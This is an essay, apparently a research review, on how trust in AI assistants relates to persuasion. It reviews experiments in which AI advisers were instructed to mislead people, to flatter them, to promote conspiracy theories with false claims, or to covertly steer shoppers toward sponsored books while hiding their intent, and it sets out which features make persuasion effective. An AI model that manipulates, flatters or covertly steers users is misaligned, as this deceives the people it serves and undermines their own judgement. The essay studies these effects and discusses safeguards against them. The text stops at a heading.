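At a reliability of 0.80, the odds that the assistant's answer is right are 4 × 0.67 = 2.67, a probability of 73%, so the user should switch to it. After four observed errors, the odds fall to 1.33 × 0.67 = 0.89, or 47%, so the user should keep their own answer, though the margin is narrow. In Experiment 1, where people were about as unsure as this user, 61% still switched.

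If someone is 95% sure of their own answer, the same formula gives even the proven adviser, at 0.86, only a 24% chance of being right when it disagrees. Yet two thirds of participants in that position gave way. Their confidence was a poor guide, however, because Jones and colleagues found that 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. If a "nearly certain" answer is right only 55% of the time, the proven adviser has an 83% chance of being right when it disagrees. Deferring to it was a sensible policy that failed because the researchers had deliberately picked a question the participant had answered correctly.

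How far errors lower trust also depends on the starting belief. A heavy user who has had hundreds of satisfactory answers might start at Beta(80, 20), which has the same mean of 0.80. Four errors would then lower expected reliability only to 80/104, or 0.77. Such a small drop is reasonable if the earlier answers were right, but if they only seemed right, the user's firm trust is based on answers nobody checked.

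Participants without feedback did notice something about the adviser's accuracy, which the example leaves out for simplicity. In Experiment 2, they rated the always-wrong adviser as making mistakes somewhat more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They also resisted many of its false claims in the first four conversations, where they knew more about the subject. But in the fifth, they followed it as readily as people whose adviser had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

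### Whether trust can grow

Experiment 4 compared an AI adviser, now GPT-5, with human advisers. The AI persuaded participants to accept its assigned answer in 83% of conversations, and the humans did so in 65%. The AI was already more persuasive in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. The human advisers were other participants defending answers they had been given and often didn't understand, so the result doesn't show that people would believe a chatbot over a doctor. The AI's advantage also doesn't seem to come from people trusting an adviser more because it is a machine. Nobody told participants who they were talking to, and those who mistook a human adviser for an AI were no easier or harder to persuade. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans' and used mathematics far more often.

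A good record helped the AI but not the human advisers. The AI succeeded in the final conversation 90% of the time if it had always been right before, and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For humans, the difference was a negligible 6 points. People noticed when human advisers had a good record, but gave them little credit for it. One explanation is that when an adviser defends a correct answer in a muddled way, people think the adviser got it right by luck.

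Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models appears to "start high and is lost rather than gained". Consistent with this, the success rate of the AI that was always right rose only slightly, from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, which could be chance. But this comparison makes growth harder to detect, because the AI mostly defended true answers in the first conversation and did so only half the time in the last. Against a fairer baseline, its success rose from 74% to 90%, though that analysis was exploratory and the evidence borderline. The jump from 38% to 67% in Experiment 3 also suggests that people can gain trust. The conclusion fits best when users are unsure of their own answer, because they then follow the adviser about nine times in ten from the start, which leaves almost no room for trust to grow.

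### Mistaken or misleading

Participants who received feedback could tell that an adviser was unreliable, but not why. After Experiment 1, they rated how likely it was that the adviser's wrong statements were honest errors, and that somebody had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the adviser that was always wrong, the average rating was 5.7 out of 7 for honest errors and 5.9 for instructions. In fact, it had been told to mislead them and could have answered correctly if asked.

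The two explanations call for different responses. A user who blames ignorance lowers competence trust, checks more on difficult subjects, and may still assume that the assistant is on their side. A user who suspects it was following an instruction also has reason to doubt its benevolence, even on subjects it knows well. An adviser that always misleads is useful on a two-choice question, because the user can pick the other answer. Few participants seem to have reasoned this way. They rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most still followed its recommendation.

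### Agreement and flattery

Jones and colleagues had the adviser agree with each participant in exactly two of the first four conversations, so that agreement could not stand in for accuracy. Ordinary assistants have no limit on how often they agree with a user. Earlier research by Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung, which Jones and colleagues discuss, found that people without feedback came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Relying on agreement works fairly well for people who are usually right. But if a user counts every agreeable answer as correct, four such answers move Beta(8, 2) to Beta(12, 2), even if all four are false.

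Excessive agreement or flattery by an AI assistant is usually called *sycophancy*. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This sycophancy was not limited to the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, since the study used an older version of GPT-4o.

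The researchers then tested how people respond to it. In an experiment described in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Half talked to a version instructed to treat their behaviour as justified, and half to a version that treated it as unjustified. People told they were right rated the AI 8% higher on "performance trust", which is close to competence trust, and 9% higher on "moral trust". The moral scale covers truthfulness, genuineness and goodwill, so it is a fair measure of benevolence trust. These people were also 13% more willing to use the AI again for similar questions, thought themselves more in the right, and were less inclined to apologise or make amends.

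Agreement therefore raised both kinds of trust, though the AI had given no sign of greater skill. Users did not seem to recognise the agreement as flattery. In written comments, they called the sycophantic version "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. According to The Decoder, neither a machine-like tone nor a note that the answer came from an AI weakened the effects of sycophancy in the published experiments.

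The comparison was between an AI that takes the user's side and one that takes the other side, so it can't separate trust gained by flattering from trust lost by criticising. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that the difference comes from lost trust. It compared an assistant's default behaviour with an "objective" version and two deliberately sycophantic ones. Average trust was 4.26 out of 5 for the default and 3.73 for the objective version, and neither sycophantic version scored higher than the default. If typical assistants are already as agreeable as Cheng and colleagues found, more flattery may add little trust, while removing the existing flattery would probably lower trust scores. That gives companies that train their models on users' ratings a reason to keep it.

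The conflict experiment can't show whether the extra trust makes an assistant's later advice more persuasive, because participants rated their trust only after hearing the verdict. Jones and colleagues found a hint in their transcripts. When the AI flattered a participant in its first message, its odds of winning the argument were about 2.5 times as high, even after they adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. But they did not assign flattery at random, so the model may have flattered people who already seemed willing to listen.

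An AI can also gain trust while misleading people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. Agreement with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale when the AI had argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it had argued against it.

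That difference of 0.15 points is too small to rely on. The researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and it was only marginal when they repeated the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o. Their paper is also inconsistent about the four experiments combined, with one passage reporting slightly higher trust after the AI argued against the theory and the abstract and discussion reporting the opposite. Misleading people did not seem to reduce their trust in the AI. More than a fifth of the checkable claims that GPT-4o made for the theories were false, and participants had no way to tell during the conversation. Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI promoting the theory may also have seemed more collaborative because it affirmed something people already half believed. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting point, which again shows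 how much depends on someone supplying the feedback.

Costello and colleagues pooled the same four experiments and looked for traits, measured beforehand, that predicted how much the AI could change someone's belief. They calculated the swing between being argued into a theory and being argued out of it, which was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter. People one standard deviation higher in trust had a swing 5.4 points larger. This is consistent with amplification, though trusting people may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

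However, the swing was 4.2 points smaller among frequent users of AI. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people use an assistant, come to trust it and so become easier to persuade. Frequent users may have seen enough mistakes to be careful, or they may have been harder to persuade to begin with. Either way, counting how often people use an assistant is a poor substitute for asking how much they trust it.

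### A conversational manner

Trust can also rise because of how an assistant talks. In a study described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, and had each of them submit one question. Every answer was wrong, and some were absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was highly conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that conversation weakens a common assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement.

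This seems to conflict with the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where a warmer tone did not detectably change trust. But both versions of the assistant there were conversational, and the warmer one only added emojis and praise. An assistant that answers a user's particular question in natural language may already have most of the credibility it can gain from its conversational style.

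Liao and Sundar also tested a remedy. They showed some participants a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. They gave others a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and required some of them to click it. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims.

A button of this kind lets users get ground-truth feedback without waiting for events to prove the assistant wrong, but they have to want it. Nearly half of the participants checked when they could, which is encouraging, but they had just been asked to help test a new product, which may have made them more likely to check. People who click voluntarily may also have doubts already, in which case the fall in trust among them overstates the effect of an optional button. A fairer test compares everyone who had to click with everyone who had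 no button. The button also works only for questions with evidence to look up, such as one about ginger and chemotherapy, and not for personal questions such as whether to forgive a brother.

### Attachment

Users may also depend on an assistant because they have grown fond of it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with AIs of varying warmth for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. To make the model warmer or colder, the researchers added or subtracted a fixed pattern of numbers, called a *steering vector*, in its internal processing. The warmest replies included jokes, disclosures about the AI "itself" and expressions of interest in the user's life, while the coldest were formal and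 distant.

On scales from 0 to 100, people who used the warmer versions of the AI felt 10.3 points better understood and were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. The warmer versions were also more engaging, but this advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. People who used them scored 2.7 points higher on a measure of reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, but they did not find it more helpful. This pattern is the reverse of what happens when trust follows accuracy.

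The effect on reliance was small, and the subject of the conversations mattered more. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional topics scored 7 points higher on reliance after one week, and 10 points higher after four, than people assigned to discuss politics. Access to earlier conversations, a form of personalisation, made no detectable difference. Moderately warm versions, not the warmest, produced the strongest attachment. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already slightly warm.

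Flattery may have a similar effect over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 participants, including one experiment that lasted three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, users of a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. This preference and the attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured are different from persuasion, but an assistant that people consult more often has more chances to influence them, even if each conversation is no more persuasive than before.

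### Persuasion over weeks, and the missing months

Only a few studies have tracked trust and persuasion together over time. In the clearest example, *Persuasion at First Sight?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2024), 242 people in the Netherlands used a text-based virtual assistant for recipes over 15 weekdays. On days 5, 10 and 15, it also recommended a little-known brand of lemonade. Participants then rated the brand and their trust in the assistant's competence, benevolence and integrity.

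Average trust rose only from 4.76 to 4.81 on a seven-point scale, while opinions of the lemonade rose from 4.55 to 4.91. The researchers then compared each person with their own average, which removes stable differences such as a generally trusting nature. People who trusted the assistant more than usual on day 10 liked the lemonade more than usual on day 15. This timing is consistent with growing trust causing persuasion. However, the pattern did not appear between days 5 and 10, and trust never predicted whether people intended to buy the drink. The study did not randomly assign changes in trust, so a run of good dinners could have improved opinions of both the assistant and its lemonade. The number of conversations didn't predict trust, but almost everyone used the assistant nearly every day, which left little variation to study.

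The assistant also followed a fixed script, so it could not answer objections as a modern one can. Ischen and colleagues analysed only people who completed all three questionnaires, about 60% of those they recruited. Those who found the assistant useless had probably stopped replying. Real users also drop out, which makes long-term trust hard to interpret. If disappointed users leave, average trust among those who remain rises even if no one's trust has changed.

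The longest of these experiments last about a month, and longer use might change people in ways that five conversations in one sitting can't show. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people who judged whether news items were real or fake, with and without an AI's help. The AI improved their accuracy by 21% while they used it, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without it had fallen by 15.3%. The sample is small, but if the result holds up, regular users may become less able to notice the errors that ought to lower their trust.

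No study here has varied an assistant's accuracy for months, let some users learn the correct answers, and then compared how far the same argument moves each group. Such an experiment could also show whether trust carries over from one subject to another. People can see whether a recipe works or a spreadsheet formula gives the right total, and most everyday feedback on assistants is of this kind. Jones and colleagues built up their adviser's record on the same sort of question they later tested it on. We still don't know whether a year of good recipes and working formulas would make someone easier to persuade about a pension or how to vote.

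## Influence that does not depend on trust

An assistant can change someone's mind without having helped them before. In most persuasion experiments, people talk for about ten minutes with a program they have no history with, and their opinions still shift. One explanation is that assistants persuade mainly through what they say and how much they say. If that is right, a distrustful user who keeps reading is almost as easy to persuade as a trusting one.

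### The effect of information

The largest body of evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 language models. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on one of 707 political issues, talked to a model that argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it was given about the participant.

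| What the researchers changed | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same selection of replies, for commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
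| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed mainly in their *post-training*, which shapes a model's behavior after its initial training on a large body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to build a *reward model*, which predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn the assistant drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose one. Their preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), reports that this raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect.

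Personalisation had little effect by comparison, and no method added more than 1 point. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party.

The instructions given to assistants are the best clue to why some persuade more. The researchers tested eight, and the most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experiences, two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners, both did worse than the plain instruction. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

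Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion among all the versions tested, and 75% among models with commercial post-training. These associations don't establish that the additional claims caused the persuasion, because an instruction to use evidence also changes other aspects of a response. The correlation across instructions was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the strength of the link is uncertain.

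More persuasive assistants also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that an assistant combining all the most effective features would move people 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average version.

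The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The stronger evidence is that, among assistants that made the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive. A model told to produce more facts probably makes more false claims as a by-product.

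### Slowing the AI down

Later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) changed the flow of information more directly. They included 18,978 text conversations in which an AI or a human tried to persuade someone. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and earned bonuses for doing well. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more.

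The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters. A tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. After the coaching, the debaters moved people by 9.7 points, which was not detectably more than before and still 4.1 points less than the AI.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

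Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference between humans and AI. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for less of the differences, 75%.

Extra claims appear to have diminishing returns. If each claim added 0.30 points, as in the earlier experiments, losing 25 of them would have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the limit reduced it by only 4.2. If having fewer claims explains the whole drop, each doubling of their number adds about 2.6 points, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40.

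But the limit changed more than the number of claims. Someone who waits a minute and a half for a short reply has more time to think of objections than someone who gets 294 words at once. People rated the slower AI 11.8 points lower for the strength of its arguments and 6.8 points lower for making them feel understood. The larger drop in the rating for argument strength fits the idea that information was the main loss, but doesn't prove it.

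The AI's reputation is unlikely to explain its advantage, because the researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human. Some must have guessed that it was an AI, since it wrote 294 words in under a second. But earlier experiments with human and AI labels found that the AI label was not consistently more persuasive.

Trust that forms during the conversation is harder to rule out. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive, and their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. If so, making more claims could work partly by making the source look competent, and the effect would then depend partly on competence trust.

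Most of this influence fades. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The effect on giving was no longer detectable about four and a half months later.

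### Tailored arguments and unchanged trust

An assistant can also influence people without adding any facts. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. Participants saw real market data and a case for and against each company, and no ranking was clearly correct. They then discussed the choice with GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The researchers had assigned GPT-5.4 one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of what the participant thought.

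For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their job, age, income, household and values. For example, it might remind someone close to retirement that they had less time to wait for a risky drug to pay off. The other half got the same evidence and sequence of arguments without the tailoring. With tailoring, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. Tailoring also brought participants' rankings closer to the AI's. Matching the AI's writing style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

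Trust was nearly the same with and without tailored arguments. On a scale from 0 to 7, average performance (competence) trust was 5.41 with tailoring and 5.25 without, and average moral (benevolence) trust was 5.05 with tailoring and 4.98 without. Participants who received tailored arguments felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct, intelligent or likeable.

A small change in trust may explain a little of tailoring's effect on rankings, but it is very unlikely to explain most of it. Rahman and colleagues' equivalence test ruled out trust differences larger than 0.4 standard deviations (SD), a generous limit that they chose after collecting the data. The observed difference in performance trust was 0.12 SD, while tailoring moved rankings towards the AI by about 0.32 SD. For trust to explain the whole effect, each SD of trust would have to move rankings by more than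 2.5 SD. Even if the true difference in trust were 0.37 SD, near the top of the plausible range, each SD would have to move rankings by almost 0.9 SD.

The size of the tailoring effect seems inconsistent with the 0.43 points that personalisation added in the political experiments. The difference is partly due to what Rahman and colleagues measured. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and tailoring made almost no difference to those ratings. The gap between the AI's first and last choices widened by 27.6 points with tailoring and 27.4 without. A small influence can still reverse the order of options that are nearly equal. Age and income also bear directly on an investment, but they may have little to do with whether a policy is a good idea.

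Rahman and colleagues also found that participants who began further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. The researchers take this as a sign that scepticism is not the same as resistance. The result shows that people can disagree with an assistant and still shift towards its view. However, participants who began further away also had more room to move, and they covered no larger a share of that distance than others did, so the result doesn't show that the people who thought least of the advice followed it most.

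Investment experience gives a clearer example of greater influence alongside lower trust. Less experienced participants felt more influenced than experienced ones (5.14 against 4.29 out of 7), yet their moral trust was lower (4.75 against 5.46). They also tended to move further towards the AI's ranking, although that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If benevolence trust were the main source of influence, the experienced investors should have been easier to sway.

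### Two kinds of trust that cancel out

In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, the most persuasive assistant was neutral in tone and did not tailor its explanations. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made it about 7 points less persuasive, while adding both left it about as persuasive as it was with neither.

The results probably differ because of what the tailoring contributed. In the investment task, personal details were reasons to prefer one company. In the flood task, the assistant explained a city's budget with analogies from the participant's job or hobbies, which made its answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this padding diluted the arguments. That fits the view that tailoring persuades through its content, so a personal detail helps only if it is relevant to the decision.

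Each extra point of competence trust on a seven-point scale was associated with 3.5 points more persuasion, while each extra point of emotional trust was associated with 2.9 points less. But people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Someone a point higher on both would be persuaded only about half a point more, so if a questionnaire averaged the two, trust would appear almost unrelated to persuasion.

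The negative figure for emotional trust is weak evidence that feeling comfortable with an assistant protects people from influence. It compares people with the same level of competence trust, and the two measures overlap so much that their separate estimates are unstable. It is safer to conclude that competence trust had the more consistent link with influence, because, unlike emotional trust, it also predicted reliance.

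Reliance was high whatever the assistant's style. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Every group saw the assistant's arguments, so some of these people might have switched anyway. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, so random changes of mind probably don't explain most of the switching. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI reported less trust in the assistant's competence but relied on it more.

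### A less trusted fundraiser

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) found a similar split when they changed the assistant's personality. Their 360 participants in Europe each spent three minutes with one of eight chatbots raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Each chatbot was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to donate.

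Pessimistic chatbots scored 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 points lower on competence, but tended to raise slightly more in donations. Among individuals, each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations and each extra point of competence with €0.92 more, while perceived benevolence had no detectable link to giving. If those links were causal and nothing else had changed, the pessimistic chatbots would have raised about €0.55 less per person (0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92).

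People clearly felt worse after talking to a pessimistic chatbot. Genç and colleagues suggest that participants may have donated to feel better, but did not test this. Participants also rated the chatbot after deciding how much to give, so those who gave more may have rated it more favorably to make sense of their choice. The difference in donations was very small and borderline significant (p = 0.05), so it is poor evidence that pessimism increases donations, but better evidence that a less trusted assistant can raise just as much.

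### Trust as a threshold

A good reply to all this is that persuasion still requires trust, because facts persuade only people who believe them. If an assistant reports that a congestion charge cut traffic by a fifth in another city, the figure will not persuade a user who assumes the assistant invented it. On this view, users must be willing to accept unchecked claims before the number of claims can matter, but once they are willing, more trust adds little. The experiments would then have found weak links between trust and persuasion because nearly everyone in them already trusted the assistant enough.

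The debater experiments offer some support. People were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People seem to have believed most of what they read. The claims the researchers counted were the kind that a reader must either check or take on trust. In the investment experiment, too, every group's trust ratings were well above the midpoint of the scale.

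A threshold might also explain why the partisan warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment seemed to work mainly by stopping a minority from reversing their view. The warning may have lowered those people's trust below the level at which they would accept the assistant's claims, while everyone else's trust stayed above it.

Still, the level of trust required must be low. In the debater study, ordinary members of the public shifted strangers' views by 4.7 points in an anonymous chat. If a stranger with no credentials can earn enough trust to persuade people, requiring that trust does little to protect them, and mild scepticism about AI won't protect them either.

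The argument also does not cover every kind of influence. Rahman and colleagues' participants could see the same company data the AI used, so they did not have to take its facts on trust. Yazan and colleagues wrote the assistant's arguments as opinions, without factual claims. In both cases, the assistant's contribution was its choice of what to emphasise. A user can distrust an adviser's motives and still recognise a good point. Some users may have deferred to the AI's judgement about which points mattered, which also takes a kind of trust, but they could have weighed those points themselves.

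So the threshold argument is strong where an assistant supplies facts that the user can't easily check, and weaker where it selects and frames facts that the user already has. If trust works as a threshold, it could still matter even though the earlier results show only a weak link between trust and persuasion among ordinary users. Perhaps almost none of those users distrusted the assistant enough to be less persuaded by it.

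### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to vary trust and the number of claims independently in one experiment. They could vary trust through an adviser's track record, as Jones and colleagues did, and ask participants how much they trust the adviser before the test conversation. The adviser would then argue for the same position with either 12 or 37 checkable claims from a fixed list.

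The two versions should have the same length and speed, so the version with 12 claims would need filler sentences that make no checkable claim. Because filler may itself weaken an argument, another group should get the 12 claims without it. Participants should also say afterwards which claims they believed. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the extra 25 claims would add under each explanation.

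| Added persuasion from 25 more claims, in percentage points (invented) | Very low trust | Ordinary trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity works regardless of trust | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trust amplifies the effect of quantity | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Trust is a threshold | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The very low trust group matters most, because an experiment with only ordinary and high trust couldn't distinguish the first row from the last. It is also the hardest to create, since people who deeply distrust an adviser may stop reading. The researchers would have to count the people who stop, because stopping is one way distrust protects them.

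Such an experiment would have to be large. If opinion shifts have a standard deviation of about 20 points, researchers comparing two levels of trust would need about 3,100 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that distrust removes the whole 4-point gain. They would need about 12,500 for the same chance of detecting that it removes half. That is feasible, since the *Science* experiments had almost 77,000 participants.

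The closest existing design is Jones and colleagues' comparison of full conversations with one-line hints, and its results only weakly favoured amplification. But a hint contains no argument, so the comparison can't show what happens when an adviser makes 37 claims instead of 12. A conversation also lets people ask questions, which is a separate difference from the number of claims.

### Why trust questionnaires are a poor proxy for influence

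Trust scores can miss influence because of when researchers ask about trust and what they ask. Participants in the investment and charity experiments, like those in the flood-barrier experiment, rated the assistant only after making their decision. The questions were also about the assistant in general, and a user can think an assistant is unreliable overall but still accept its answer about a warranty because the answer sounds reasonable or checking it would take too long.

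Comparing more and less trusting people also doesn't show whether a more trustworthy assistant would be more persuasive. Trusting people may give more to any charity, whichever chatbot asks. Trust and donations would then be linked even if making a chatbot more trustworthy raised no extra money, which is the pattern Genç and colleagues found. If trust works as a threshold, trust scores are even less informative, because the difference between a 5 and a 6 doesn't matter when both users already accept what they read.

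Ratings can also change while behaviour stays the same. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label did not change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice. They also cite work by Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces that make people think before accepting an AI's answer. Users gave the worst ratings to the versions that most reduced excessive reliance, so a company choosing by those ratings would have rejected the most protective design.

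## Whether users notice they are being steered, and whether labels help

Even if mild scepticism offers little protection, users might protect themselves by noticing when an assistant pushes a particular answer and discounting what it says. This matters most for *steering*, which means moving users towards an option that someone else, such as a provider or sponsor, has chosen. Users who don't notice steering on their own might notice it if it is labelled. Two experiments published in 2026 tested these safeguards, one with shopping and the other with personal advice.

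### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular American e-book readers to choose an e-book to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 real titles with an average price of $7.40. The researchers' software picked a random fifth of the books it showed and treated them as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop.

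- **Search with placement:** an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, without a label.
- **Chat with placement:** an assistant showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** the same assistant had instructions to persuade participants to choose sponsored books.
- **Persuasion with disclosure:** the assistant had the same instructions, but participants read beforehand that it would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a "Sponsored" label.
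- **Hidden persuasion:** the assistant had instructions to persuade subtly, so that participants would not notice.

Each chat participant talked to one of five models, assigned at random. Three were American (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The researchers found no significant differences between the models, so the results probably don't come from one company's training.

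| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first or replacing the search page with a chat made little difference. Adding an instruction to persuade raised the share of people in the chat who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points.

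The assistants promoted sponsored books partly by playing down the others. They wrote 67 more words on average about sponsored books, and they often added caveats to the alternatives or described them in only a line or two, without enthusiasm. These two habits were the most strongly associated with participants choosing a sponsored book. But the researchers did not randomly assign the habits, so a participant's own preferences may have influenced both what the assistant wrote and what the participant chose.

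The assistants rarely made outright false claims. More often, they made plausible claims about a book's reception that the catalogue couldn't confirm. A fact-checking button like the one Liao and Sundar tested might catch some of those claims, but it would not show that the assistant had described four other books too briefly.

### How many people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. *Detection accuracy* is the share of the named books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

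The persuasion group's average was low (17.9%) because most of the group never suspected steering. Only 22.3% reported any bias, but those people were right about 80.1% of the books they named (0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179), so people who suspected steering could usually tell what the assistant was promoting.

Persuasion changed the choices of at least 34 people in every 100, but only 22 noticed anything. So even if everyone who noticed was also swayed, at least about 12 in every 100 were swayed without noticing. If noticing made no difference to whether people were swayed, the number would be about 27.

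Telling the assistant to hide its intent cut detection accuracy to 9.5%, and only 14.6% of people reported bias. Judging by the published accuracy figures, about 10% reported bias even when the assistant only placed sponsored books first, so hidden persuasion made few additional people suspicious.

But hiding the persuasion also made the assistant less persuasive. Participants chose sponsored books 40.7% of the time, 13.8 points more than with placement alone. Open persuasion had added 34.4 points. The hidden persuader described the books more evenly, and the gap in length between its descriptions of sponsored and other books shrank from 67 words to 29. Differences in persuasive technique accounted for 57% of the loss in influence. So a company that wanted to avoid notice would have given up about 60% of the extra sponsored choices that open persuasion produced. It might still accept that,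 since the remaining 40% could amount to many purchases for an assistant with millions of users.

Participants had little reason to be suspicious, because the book was free and they might have enjoyed any of the suggestions. The researchers had also asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone about to spend $900 on a phone would probably compare reviews and might discover that the assistant had left out a better model. The low detection figures show how little people notice from the conversation alone, and they may overstate how often steering would succeed when people check.

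### What the "Sponsored" label changed

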